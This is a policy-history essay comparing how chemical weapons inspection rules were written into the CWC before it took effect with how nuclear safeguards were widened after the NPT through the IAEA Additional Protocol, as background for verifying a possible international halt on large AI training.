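# Inspection rights agreed before a treaty or added afterwards: chemical weapons, nuclear safeguards and an AI halt

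## The two treaties and what makes an inspection right strong

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which dates from 1968, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993, are two of the world's most widely joined arms-control treaties. Under each, a permanent international agency sends inspectors into member states to check that governments are complying. Negotiators wrote the CWC's inspection rules into a detailed annex before the treaty took effect. Inspection rights under the NPT began narrower, and a voluntary protocol widened them twenty-seven years after that treaty took effect, once the discovery of a secret Iraqi weapons programme had exposed a gap in them.

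That difference in timing is relevant to a treaty that does not yet exist, an AI halt, under which states would stop AI training above an agreed limit. This training takes place in data centres, which look much the same from outside whatever their chips are computing, so a government that joined a halt would need inspectors to find out whether its rivals had stopped.

### What each treaty forbids, and who inspects

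The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations' disarmament office, UNODA, divides its parties into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state acquire them. All other parties promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons. The treaty also preserves every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

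Article III requires only the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the field's word for the accounting, monitoring and visits that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which is older than the treaty, carries out these checks. Its safeguards system began in 1959, according to a White House fact sheet reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *New IAEA Safeguards Protocol* (1997). A Board of Governors drawn from member states approves the main safeguards documents, and a Director General runs the staff, including the inspectors.

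Each non-nuclear-weapon state takes on its duty through a comprehensive safeguards agreement, modelled on an IAEA document known as INFCIRC/153. Kerr and Nikitin (2017), in *States’ Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, a memorandum for the US Congress, explain that these agreements cover all nuclear material in all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards before the NPT had depended on checking declared material at specific facilities, so the treaty greatly extended their legal scope. In practice, Kerr and Nikitin add, the IAEA can inspect only the facilities and activities that the government has declared under such an agreement. Much of the later history results from this gap between what the agreements cover and what the IAEA can inspect.

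The CWC sets the same rules for every party. Each must destroy any chemical weapons it has, and none may develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use them, according to a summary by the NTI, a US non-profit organisation concerned with weapons of mass destruction. *Non-Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Zanders, Hart and colleagues, 2003) points out that the 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and contained no institutional verification measures. The paper calls the CWC's verification and inspection regime the most developed and intrusive of any multilateral arms-control treaty open to all states.

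The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the inspections. Unlike the IAEA, it did not exist until its treaty took effect. Each party sends it declarations, which are formal reports of the sites, materials and activities that the treaty covers, and the OPCW sends inspectors to check them. The detailed rules are in the Verification Annex. According to the OPCW's list of its parts, the annex has separate regimes for three schedules of chemicals and for other chemical production facilities, as well as a part on challenge inspections and another on investigating alleged use. The OPCW finished overseeing the destruction of all declared stockpiles in 2023 and has since shifted to preventing the weapons from coming back, according to *Chemical weapons and security threats*, a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

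### How a state comes to be bound

Inspections under either treaty depend on consent, which governments give in steps. A government signs to announce that it intends to join. It accepts the obligations by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. A state that missed the signing period can accept them in one step by acceding. The treaty binds these states only once it enters into force. The NPT could enter into force only after the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other signatories had ratified it. The CWC entered into force 180 days after Hungary deposited the sixty-fifth ratification.

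Years can pass between these steps. According to a list kept by the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, Afghanistan signed the CWC in January 1993 and ratified it in September 2003. Andorra acceded in 2003 without having signed. Israel has signed but not ratified, so it does not have to accept OPCW inspections. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have neither signed nor ratified.

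The placement of inspection rules determines what a government accepts when it ratifies a treaty. The CWC's Verification Annex is part of the treaty, so a state that joins must accept it along with the ban. Article III of the NPT creates a binding duty to accept safeguards but leaves their content to a second agreement, which each state negotiates with the IAEA, alone or in a group. The original parties had to begin negotiations within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and bring the agreement into force within eighteen months of the start of talks. Not all states have kept to this timetable. In *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the IAEA counted three non-nuclear-weapon parties that still had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force on 30 June 2025.

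The Additional Protocol adds a third layer of consent, because no party to the NPT has to accept it. It widens what a state must declare and where inspectors may go. The IAEA overview *Additional Protocol* describes it as an addition to a safeguards agreement, with no standing on its own. If a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement opts for the protocol, it must accept all of it. States with narrower agreements, including the five nuclear-weapon states, may choose which measures to accept. In 1997 the United States said it would accept the whole protocol except where information or locations of direct national security significance were involved.

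The NPT's parties could instead have sought to amend the treaty under Article VIII, which requires approval by a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party then on the IAEA's Board. Even an approved amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so an unwilling government could have refused to be bound either way.

Consent can also end, since a party may leave the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The main way to inspect without consent is through the UN Security Council, which can impose inspections under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, as it did on Iraq in 1991. Zanders and colleagues see a fundamental difference between the inspections in Iraq, a hostile country, and those under the CWC, whose parties agreed to cooperate when they ratified.

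### The order of events

Both regimes changed within a few weeks in 1997. The CWC entered into force on 29 April. On 8 May Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, told the first conference of the CWC's parties in The Hague that he expected the IAEA's Board to adopt a model protocol the following week. The Board did so on 15 May, and in September Australia became the first country to sign its own protocol, as the IAEA announced in *First Accession to Additional Safeguards Protocol* (1997). The chemical negotiators had already finished their work years earlier, having met in Geneva from 1972 to 1992, according to the ICRC's *Chemical Weapons Convention enters into force*.

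| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 1968 | Governments conclude the NPT in London, Moscow and Washington | UNODA |
| 1970 | The NPT enters into force | Kerr and Nikitin |
| 1972 | Negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty begin in Geneva | ICRC |
| 1991 | Inspectors uncover Iraq's secret nuclear programme | Disarmament Diplomacy |
| September 1992 | Negotiators conclude the CWC | Zanders and colleagues |
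| 13 January 1993 | The CWC opens for signature in Paris | NTI |
| June 1995 | The IAEA's Board approves stronger measures under existing agreements | Disarmament Diplomacy |
| 29 April 1997 | The CWC enters into force, Verification Annex included | OPCW |
| 15 May 1997 | The IAEA's Board approves the model Additional Protocol | IAEA |

The NPT required safeguards from its first day, and an agency with a decade of inspection experience was there to apply them. Access to places and activities that governments had not declared came later. The table is therefore not a controlled comparison between a treaty that settled inspection first and one that left it for later.

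Not all of the later strengthening needed new consent from states. The measures of June 1995 included no-notice inspections at key points in nuclear facilities and environmental sampling at places inspectors could already visit. In environmental sampling, inspectors collect traces that can reveal nuclear activity. The Board approved both measures under the IAEA's existing legal authority. Only the second package, which required wider declarations and access, had to go into a protocol that each state could accept or decline.

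The chemical weapons rules also kept changing after 1997. Zanders and colleagues record an amendment of 31 October 1999 to Part VI of the Verification Annex, which covers the most tightly controlled chemicals. The OPCW also kept developing its working practices, adding a Centre for Chemistry and Technology in 2023. The two treaties therefore differ only in degree. The CWC's parties accepted most of their inspection obligations at once, when they ratified it, while the NPT's parties accepted theirs in stages, and some have never accepted the last stage.

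### Six tests of strength

In his speech of 8 May 1997, extracts of which appeared in Disarmament Diplomacy, Blix said that no inspector can positively detect that a country has no secret nuclear activities. Inspectors can only infer it from the absence of evidence to the contrary, and the inference is as good as the country's openness and the information and access they had. Complete certainty would be prohibitively expensive even if it were technically possible, so the aim is an acceptably high level of assurance. On this view, an inspection right is strong to the extent that finding nothing after using it gives other governments good reason to believe there is nothing to find.

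The strength of an inspection right depends on which places inspectors can reach, who can trigger a visit, how fast it happens, whether the host can refuse, how many states the right binds, and whether anyone uses it.

An inspection right's reach can range from only the sites a government has declared to any place in the country. Access to declared sites works against a government that diverts material from a known plant. It helps little against a plant the government never declared, and the White House conceded in its 1997 fact sheet that IAEA safeguards were not designed to find one.

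Inspection rights also differ in who can start a visit. The agency plans routine inspections, which are regular visits to declared sites. A challenge inspection under the CWC can go to any site, declared or not, but begins only when one party demands it of another. The accusing government takes a diplomatic risk and may have to reveal some of its intelligence. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can itself specify the location it wants to see, so no single state has to make an accusation.

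Speed matters because a host with enough warning can move equipment or clean a room. But fast access does not make up for a right that covers too few sites. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that a proposed nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia permits inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared nuclear sites. Inspectors might well catch a hurried clean-up at one of those sites, but this right would not let them visit an undeclared one.

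The rules determine whether a host can legally refuse an inspection or shield part of a site, and what the agency can do next. If a state denies access under the Additional Protocol, the Director General can call for a special inspection, an extra visit under the comprehensive safeguards agreement, though this may need the Board's approval (Kerr and Nikitin). In practice, a host may not comply with the rules. Iran told the agency on 2 February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made the normal implementation of safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA 2026). A legal duty to admit inspectors is worth much less if a government can bear the consequences of ignoring it.

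The number of states bound by an inspection right needs careful interpretation, even though it seems the easiest test to apply. A right that binds nearly every country may not bind the few that matter most, and two states may belong to the same treaty on different terms, as nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states do under the NPT.

Use is the hardest test to interpret. The challenge inspection had been available for twenty-three years and had never been used when *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention: Venturing into Uncharted Territory* (Greengarden, 2020) took up the case for one after the attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. An unused right may be deterring violations, and Blix thought it reasonable to assume that verification has some deterrent effect. But it may also be unused because no government dares to invoke it.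 Non-use fits both explanations, so this test needs evidence about occasions when a state had grounds to request an inspection and did not.

A right can do well on one of these tests and poorly on another, and the Additional Protocol is the clearest example. Its reach is wide, and President Clinton, welcoming it in May 1997, said that it would allow inspections "at all suspicious sites, not just at declared sites". But inspectors have this wider access only in states that have brought a protocol into force. On 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements, of which 144 also had an Additional Protocol. Twenty-eight years after the Board approved the model text, inspectors had none of the protocol's extra rights in the other 47 states, about a quarter of the total.

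The number of states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol is still rising slowly. It went from 138 in June 2025 to 140 a year later, according to a statement that the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) delivered to the IAEA's Board. The mission also said that, without a protocol, the agency cannot credibly assure other governments that a state as a whole has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

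## How the chemical weapons inspection rules were settled before the treaty took effect

The CWC's inspection rules, which bind every party, took at least eight years to write, and more than four further years passed before anyone could use them. Governments began discussing a chemical weapons ban in Geneva in 1968. The ICRC dates the negotiations proper from 1972, and the draft that grew into the treaty dates only from 1984. Governments agreed on a text in 1992, and it entered into force in 1997, 29 years after the discussions began.

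### A draft written by consensus

The talks took place in the Conference on Disarmament, which had forty member states in the late 1980s and could decide nothing unless all of them agreed. According to UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), the online edition of a 1990 guide by the UN's disarmament research institute, members discussed chemical weapons only in plenary meetings until 1980. They then set up a working group, and in 1984 turned it into a committee with a mandate to negotiate the whole treaty "except for its final drafting". Most delegations wanted to delete that phrase, which they thought showed a lack of commitment. The United States kept opposing the change and gave no public reason. The Conference met for only about six months a year.

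The committee kept a single draft, known as the rolling text, and updated it every session. It added any wording that every delegation accepted. If delegations proposed rival versions, or even one objected, the committee could bracket the passage and record objections in footnotes. The draft bound no government until the treaty was complete, so a government could let an inspection rule into the text while waiting to see what it would get in return. According to UNIDIR, the main articles kept their 1984 structure almost unchanged, while the technical annexes changed considerably and grew in number.

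### The open invitation and the Soviet answer

George Bush, then US vice-president, brought the 1984 draft to Geneva on 18 April. His speech, recorded in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), starts from the problem that chemical munitions look much like ordinary ones and a weapons plant is hard to tell from a commercial plant. Bush argued that a government giving up its own weapons had to know that other parties had destroyed all their declared stocks and production plants and had no others. Inspectors stationed at declared sites could confirm the destruction but could not rule out a hidden stockpile.

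Bush proposed an "open invitation" for undeclared sites, under which each party would open all its military, government-owned or government-controlled facilities to international inspection on short notice. He conceded that every country, including the United States, would lose some secrecy, but said his government would accept this because the risk of detection would deter violations.

By July 1984 The Christian Science Monitor was describing a demand to inspect "anywhere, anytime". An article from the U.S. Army traces the phrase to the draft's wording on unimpeded access to any location that the government controls. Bush's invitation was narrower than the slogan because it did not extend to privately owned plants. The Soviet state owned its industry, while private companies owned most American chemical plants, so the same terms would have opened much more of the Soviet economy to inspection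 than of the American one.

Even so, the proposal shocked other governments. Smithson explains in *Still Rudderless*, an essay on the convention's first two years, that states then monitored arms control agreements with satellites and other intelligence. The United States and the Soviet Union had not yet carried out even routine on-site inspections of each other under such an agreement, and first did so in mid-1988 under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Critics quoted in the American press feared that the demand could end the chemical weapons talks. The Soviet Union dismissed the draft at once, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists, a US research and advocacy group, but the committee still used it as the basis of the rolling text. In 1986 US officials told reporters that the talks had stalled and that a key obstacle was the Soviet Union's refusal to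 allow short-notice visits to suspect sites (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stall on Chemical Arms, U.S. Aides Say*).

The Soviet position changed on 6 August 1987. The Conference on Disarmament's *Acta definitiva de la 428a. sesión plenaria* (1987) records Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze's address to the Conference, in which he accepted mandatory challenge inspections without a right of refusal and invited delegations to visit Shikhany, a military chemical site. By the end of that year, the Federation of American Scientists judged that the Soviet Union had agreed to every major provision of the 1984 verification proposal, although many important details remained open. Both large possessors of chemical weapons now supported access to undeclared sites, the hardest part of the treaty. The United States also had to take its own proposal more seriously, because while Moscow was refusing, it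 could demand this access with little prospect of having to grant it.

### How trial inspections produced managed access

After the agreement in principle, defence ministries still had to work out what they would do when foreign inspectors arrived at a nuclear weapons store. Cooper (1990), technical adviser to the British delegation, set out the problem in *Inspections on Request*. Inspectors might go to a missile assembly plant, a communications facility or a command complex, and the host could not plausibly deny a secret site's existence once another government had named it. The accusing state could also send an observer. The host therefore had to satisfy inspectors about chemical weapons while revealing little about anything else.

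Britain tested this in six practice challenge inspections on its own territory. The early ones went badly. Inspectors had to argue for access a little at a time, and sometimes found a building empty when they got in. They became more suspicious and demanded more. In response, British officials devised what they called random selective access, and Cooper describes two sites where they tried it.

At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the host team let inspectors choose any 20 per cent of the visible bunkers in a high-security area. Inspectors waited while staff covered sensitive features inside the chosen bunkers. Anyone going in or out had to submit to checks, so that nobody could take anything away during the delay. The inspectors saw inside nuclear stores but could not work out how many weapons the whole site held. They had no portable instruments for examining a munition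 from outside, and Cooper notes that such equipment would have made it easy to show that the payloads were not chemical.

The second site designed and produced nuclear weapon components. The host team divided one especially sensitive building into about forty zones, which did not always follow the internal walls, and let inspectors enter up to 20 per cent of them. Staff shrouded equipment only where they considered the object or area too small to contain anything relevant to the convention. They divided the most sensitive zones again and offered inspectors a further choice. Even an inspector who was a nuclear scientist could not work out the building's purpose.

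Cooper thought that letting inspectors choose the zones freely practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building. The arithmetic supports a weaker claim. If inspectors choose eight of forty zones at random and the host has hidden something in one zone, they will miss it four times in five. If the host has used ten zones, they will miss all ten about one time in thirteen. The method is therefore good at exposing a large stockpile or production line but poor at finding a small cache, although even a one-in-five chance of being caught might deter a government.

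These trials turned managed access from a general idea into a procedure that a site manager could follow. Before any inspection, the host would identify the smallest part of a missile, aircraft or room that it had to hide. It could make a restrictive first offer and relax it in steps until it reached that limit. Staff would lock away papers, log off computers and watch what they said. Cooper also advised hosts to be helpful, since inspectors who received reasonable explanations would leave sooner and be more careful with secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

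The trials also made challenge inspections seem less hostile. Negotiators had first imagined them as dramatic public accusations. By August 1990 they had agreed to call them "inspections on request", according to a chronology printed with Cooper's article, though the finished treaty went back to "challenge inspections".

Other countries also ran trials. France chose a "not particularly sensitive" army ammunition depot for its trial in June 1990, and concluded that it needed more trials. Canada and the Netherlands reported on a joint trial in January 1991, according to a Conference on Disarmament document list. In April 1991 Poland inspected two Soviet military facilities on Polish territory and presented a joint report with the Soviet Union (Conference on Disarmament (1991)). The Polish exercise was closer to real conditions in one respect, because one state was inspecting another's armed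 forces. In a national trial the same government provides both the hosts and the inspectors, so neither side has much reason to embarrass the other.

### What the chemical industry changed

The talks involved private companies mainly over routine inspections. Many chemicals used in weapons also have ordinary uses, so a ban without checks on commercial plants would have left an obvious way to evade it. But a company that let inspectors in might lose recipes, customer details or production figures to a competitor.

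Canada held a trial inspection at a Merck Frosst pharmaceutical site in Pointe-Claire, Quebec, using a model chemical from Schedule 2, the second of the treaty's three lists of controlled substances. The organisers focused more on how the site consumed the chemical and blended it into products than on how a plant would make it. This extended the question of access beyond factories that make a dangerous chemical to those that only use it. The organisers also examined how an inspection would affect confidential business information. Canada reported the results to the Conference in August 1990.

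The chemical industry also took part directly. At a conference of governments and companies in Canberra in September 1989, its representatives declared their support for a ban. The final text has a separate annex on protecting confidential information, and managed access protects commercial secrets as well as military ones.

Some delegations wanted "ad hoc" inspections of industry in addition to the routine and challenge types. Pakistan objected in August 1990 that this would give the treaty's secretariat a right to start "disguised challenge inspections" and would politicise it. The proposal failed, and the Verification Annex has no separate part for ad hoc inspections. The negotiators thus gave up a way for the agency to look into a doubtful site without waiting for one government to accuse another.

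### What the IAEA's experience offered

The negotiators had one working example of international inspection to study, the IAEA's nuclear safeguards. The US Department of Energy commissioned three national laboratories to examine it, and a scientist at Los Alamos summarised their findings in twelve lessons (Mullen, in *Verification of a Chemical Weapons Convention*). The lessons are advice for people designing the new system, and the summary does not show which negotiators followed them. It does describe close similarities between the draft treaty and the IAEA system. The planned secretariat, executive council and conference of parties matched the IAEA's secretariat, Board of Governors and General Conference. Each state would have a national authority to collect data and assist inspectors, much like the national accounting systems used in nuclear safeguards. The proposed language on peaceful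 cooperation came almost word for word from the NPT.

The IAEA's central method was less suited to chemicals. Nuclear inspectors check a material balance, in which the opening stock plus inputs minus outputs should equal the closing stock. This works for uranium and plutonium, which are radioactive and remain available for checking for years, but a controlled chemical may exist only briefly before a plant turns it into something else. Mullen concluded that full accounting at large chemical plants would be extremely expensive for both inspectors and companies, and suggested making more use of short-notice random inspections. The IAEA offered almost no model for challenge inspections, because its safeguards did not include searching for secret facilities.

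Mullen's most relevant lesson is about when to settle details. The NPT's drafters deliberately left the content of safeguards for later so that many states would accept the treaty early. Even the safeguards agreements left details to subsidiary arrangements and a separate attachment for each facility, some of which took years to negotiate.

Mullen saw drawbacks in both approaches. A few states had resisted new instruments and surveillance equipment because their existing agreements did not mention them, which is a reason not to fix too much too soon. But when each state negotiates its own terms, the terms diverge, and each new state can press for less intrusive inspections than the last one accepted. Settling details early, perhaps in the treaty itself, could in principle limit this problem, but he concluded that inspection methods change so much that flexibility is essential. The chemical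 weapons negotiators fixed far more in their treaty than the NPT's drafters had, so every party started from the same terms.

### The retreat of 1991 and the text of 1992

On 15 July 1991 the United States moved away from its own proposal by submitting a new paper with Australia, Britain and Japan. Under the paper, inspectors and the challenged state would negotiate the boundary of the site, the challenged state would have final approval, and the delay between the challenge and the inspection could be much longer. CBW Events' *July 2021 selections* (2021), part of a documentary chronology of chemical and biological weapons policy, calls this a radical departure from earlier concepts. A challenged state that controls the boundary can leave out the suspect building, and a longer delay gives it time to empty the building before inspectors arrive.

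Press reports at the time attributed the change to secret military programmes. Radar-evading stealth aircraft used a specially treated graphite cloth, and officials reportedly feared that vapour samples could reveal how it was made. The concern was understandable, but the British had already practised managed access at nuclear weapon sites, while commentators observed that the United States had not yet tried it at any of its most secret locations. Britain had long argued for more probing inspections but still co-sponsored the paper. Ten days later, Douglas Hogg, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that intrusive challenge inspections were still essential to the treaty (Hansard (1991)).

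Critics said the loopholes could make much of the agreed routine inspection system worthless. Martin Lancaster, a US congressman who observed the talks, estimated that the treaty would be "no better than 10 or 15 percent" verifiable. No method for the figure is on record, so it is best read as an expression of his alarm. France offered amendments to strengthen the text, which reportedly had the support of the other Western states and the Soviet Union (CBW Events). The United States and the Soviet Union had reversed their 1984 positions on how strict inspections should be.

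Thränert and Tucker (2007), in *Freeing the World of Chemical Weapons*, attribute the final agreement to favourable timing. Iraq's chemical weapons had threatened coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, and after the Cold War neither Washington nor Moscow still wanted a large stockpile. Negotiators agreed on a final draft on 7 August 1992 (Los Angeles Times, *After Decades, Accord Reached on Chemical Arms Draft Treaty*, 1992). The full Conference, which by then had thirty-nine members, approved it on 3 September (International Enforcement Law Reporter, *Agreement to Ban Protection, Use & Stockpiling of Chemical Weapons Is Reached*, 1992).

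The compromise restored most of the inspection scope that the 1991 paper would have removed. *The CWC challenge inspection scheme* summarizes the finished rules, under which inspectors can go to undeclared sites and the challenged state has no right to refuse them. Once a party requests an inspection, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes to stop it. The rules are broader than Bush's offer in one respect, because they also cover private sites.

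Governments gave up unrestricted access for inspectors once they arrived. The host may use managed access to protect secrets. It may also propose its own boundary for the site, but the annex requires that boundary to include the whole area the requesting state named. The host can therefore widen the inspection area but cannot exclude the suspect building, which the 1991 paper might have allowed. This arrangement depends heavily on managed access, and the British trials had given negotiators some evidence that it could work at a very secret site.

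### Accepting the ban and the annex together

Much of the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) concerns inspection. Its twenty-four articles take up about forty-five pages, and its Verification Annex takes up 112. The articles depend on the annex throughout. Article IV, for example, requires a state to open every chemical weapons storage and destruction site to systematic inspection, then refers to the annex for the procedures.

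Article XVII makes the annexes an integral part of the convention. A government could in theory try to avoid part of the treaty by making a reservation, a statement that it does not accept a particular provision. Article XXII forbids reservations to the articles and allows reservations to the annexes only if they are compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The ban on refusing a challenge inspection is in Article IX, so it is slightly better protected than much of the inspection procedure, which is in an annex.

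The US Senate resisted Article XXII, the treaty's ban on reservations. Under one of the terms of ratification that President Clinton certified in April 1997, the Senate reserved its constitutional rights despite the article, according to the text published by the Acronym Institute. Congress later wrote exemptions into the US implementing law, so the ban did not stop the United States from narrowing its obligations by other means.

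The convention now has 193 parties, and only four states have not joined. It is much more widely accepted than the Additional Protocol, although other differences between the treaties may also have contributed. Mullen pointed out that under the chemical draft every party would give up the weapons and accept inspection on equal terms, which the NPT does not require of the five nuclear-weapon states. Many governments may have found the inspection rules easier to accept for that reason. A drawback of putting the ban and the inspection rules in one treaty is that a government that objects to one inspection right has to stay out of the ban as well.

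### What a detailed annex still left open

The 112 pages did not settle everything. The 1992 draft ends with a text setting up a Preparatory Commission and a long section of material for it to work on. Signatories convened the Commission in The Hague in February 1993, and it continued until the convention entered into force. It had to build an organisation that could send out inspectors, which meant recruiting and training staff, preparing a budget, and writing declaration forms and inspection manuals.

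Some of its work concerned the scope of the inspection rights. The annex lets inspectors bring approved equipment but does not list it. It calls for agreements on how to inspect particular facilities but leaves the models for those agreements to be drafted later. States generally need not declare mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical, but the annex gives no percentage. A high threshold would exempt many plants from declaration, and therefore from routine visits.

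The Commission had an equipment list ready for the parties to approve at their first conference in May 1997. It could not agree on the concentration limits, which the parties did not finish setting until 2009, seventeen years after they had agreed on the treaty's text. The Conference on Disarmament draft treats munitions made between 1925 and 1946 as "old chemical weapons" only if they have deteriorated too far to be usable, and the Commission also did not settle on a test for that.

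Early inspections in the United States exposed more practical gaps. The annex requires inspectors to use agreed seals and markers "as appropriate" to track weapons awaiting destruction, but does not specify how many munitions they may tag. Smithson reports that US officials first proposed tagging two in each storage building. They settled on three for a building they said held only one chemical agent, then insisted on three even for buildings that held two, when at least six would have been justified.

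Precise rules caused trouble too. On another occasion, US officials turned away equipment because its seals were labelled "tamperproof", while the approved list called the same type of tape "frangible, fractural, adhesive seals".

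## How nuclear inspection rights were added after the treaty was in force

When the NPT entered into force in 1970, governments had not yet decided what inspectors could do under it. Article III required safeguards, but the IAEA had no model agreement covering a whole country. Its Board of Governors set up Committee 22, open to every member state, to write one. The committee met from June 1970 to March 1971, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history that relies heavily on the Board's records. The Board approved the text by consensus in April 1971, and the IAEA published it as INFCIRC/153.

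Committee 22 took about ten months to work out its inspection rules, while the chemical weapons negotiators later took at least eight years over theirs. The committee was short of time because the NPT set a 180-day deadline for starting talks on individual agreements.

### Why inspectors kept to agreed points

A state needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium to make a nuclear weapon, and Committee 22 regarded obtaining it as the main obstacle. The committee therefore designed the agreement around nuclear material. Inspectors would try to detect promptly whether a state had diverted significant quantities from peaceful use, and the committee hoped the risk of early detection would deter diversion.

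The agreement limits routine inspectors to strategic points, the places where they can check the account of declared material by measuring it or confirming that it has not moved. The IAEA and the state negotiate these points in advance. The limit was also a compromise, since states disagreed about how intrusive inspections should be, and a short list of agreed points reduced the burden on plant operators. Rosenthal and colleagues consider some limits of this sort essential in 1970, when the IAEA needed an affordable, technically sound system. These limits became harder to defend as uranium enrichment and plutonium processing grew cheaper and more accessible.

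The approach seems to have worked for declared material. The same history reports no significant diversion under an NPT safeguards agreement, though undetected diversions would be missing from such a record. The weak point was undeclared material, which INFCIRC/153 covers in principle. Its detailed procedures mostly help inspectors confirm that a declaration is correct, meaning that everything listed is accounted for, and offer few ways to find out whether it is complete.

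The IAEA could go further by requesting a special inspection at other locations if it considered the information it normally received inadequate. If the Board judged access essential and urgent, it could require the state to comply without delay and could report a refusal to the UN Security Council. But officials came to see such a request as confrontational, to be made only when the Director General had a compelling case. Before 1993 the IAEA had carried out only one special inspection, at the request of the Romanian government, which wanted to clear up its predecessor's activities.

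### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors were visiting its nuclear research centre at Al Tuwaitha. The centre's three declared facilities were two research reactors and a laboratory that made fuel. After the 1991 Gulf War the Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights, and they discovered that Iraq had used other buildings throughout the site to secretly separate plutonium, convert uranium into forms suitable for enrichment, test enrichment equipment and work on a neutron initiator, a component that starts the chain reaction in a bomb. Some of these buildings stood next to ones that inspectors had been visiting, but the safeguards agreement gave inspectors no routine right to enter the undeclared buildings.

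The secret programme also had larger plants elsewhere in the country and benefited from several other gaps in the rules. The table lists these gaps as Rosenthal and colleagues describe them.

| What the agreement left out | What Iraq did |
|---|---|
| Routine access beyond agreed points in declared facilities | Ran secret laboratories elsewhere on the Tuwaitha site |
| Most reporting on uranium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment | Produced more than 100 tons of ore concentrate at Al Qaim and fed it to an undeclared conversion plant |
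| Inspection of small quantities exempted from safeguards | Used exempted material for secret research at Tuwaitha |
| Reports on work that involves no nuclear material | Made parts for gas centrifuges and electromagnetic separators, two kinds of enrichment machine |
| Reports on trade in nuclear equipment | Imported centrifuge parts, specialised power supplies and conversion plant designs |
| Design information on a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived | Built large plants without having to announce them |

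Iraq broke its safeguards agreement by hiding nuclear material and plants that were already using it. But an electromagnetic enrichment plant at Ash Sharqat and a centrifuge plant at Al Furat had not yet received nuclear material, so Iraq had no firm duty to report them. Stricter enforcement of the existing rules would probably have exposed only part of the programme.

The problem lay in practice as well as in the rules. The IAEA rarely used its continuing right to recheck the design of declared facilities, and it did not systematically review published information. Officials may have assumed that national intelligence services would tell them about any secret plant. In the year before the war, governments were intercepting Iraq's purchases for its centrifuge programme, but they gave the IAEA no evidence about particular sites, perhaps because they had none. At least one government suspected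 Al Tarmiya, where Iraq had an electromagnetic enrichment plant, but it shared its suspicion only after the war and told inspectors to look for centrifuges. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that an earlier tip would have been enough, because the IAEA would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection.

### What the IAEA could do under existing agreements

Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, told a US Senate committee in 1991 that the experience in Iraq had shown how to give inspections "sharper teeth". His staff, the IAEA secretariat, began with powers they already had. In November 1991 the secretariat asked the Board to recognise that special inspections could go to undeclared locations. It also said that outside information could trigger an inspection, including information that governments had collected by "national means", a diplomatic term for intelligence.

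In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections but said it expected them only "on rare occasions". The phrase may have meant that violations would be rare, or that special inspections should be a last resort even when the IAEA had grounds for suspicion. The Board's decision did not mention intelligence, which had divided its members. Belgium and Germany recorded their disappointment, and the German representative argued that Blix had a responsibility to use all available information, whatever its source. France thought the agreed wording already allowed this. The Board did not settle what evidence the IAEA could use to invoke the right, but members accepted American satellite images a year later, when Blix sought a special inspection in North Korea.

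The secretariat also wanted earlier notice of new plants, so it proposed that states submit design information as soon as they decided to build. Germany, Cuba, Canada and Egypt objected that it was hard to tell so early which details would be relevant. Bulgaria pointed out that a state using foreign designers would need their consent. India and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) considered early design information too trivial to justify the expense of collecting it. Brazil, speaking also for Argentina, suggested that states report in stages.

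The Board adopted a staged version in 1992. States would announce a facility when they decided to build it, add details as planning advanced, and submit a completed questionnaire at least 180 days before construction began. Previously, the deadline had been 180 days before nuclear material arrived, by which time a plant could be finished. The reform needed no new treaty, but it needed some cooperation from states, because the deadlines were in technical arrangements attached to each safeguards agreement and the Board could only call on states to adapt them.

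Environmental sampling raised fewer legal problems, though some governments doubted the science. The IAEA first used the technique in Iraq, where inspectors wiped surfaces and laboratories analysed individual particles for signs of nuclear work. In 1993 Germany questioned whether the methods under study were reliable. Britain doubted that samples taken far from a site could reveal much and preferred to send inspectors. In 1995 the Board accepted sampling wherever inspectors already had access. This made access to a declared building more useful, because particles there could reveal undeclared work nearby.

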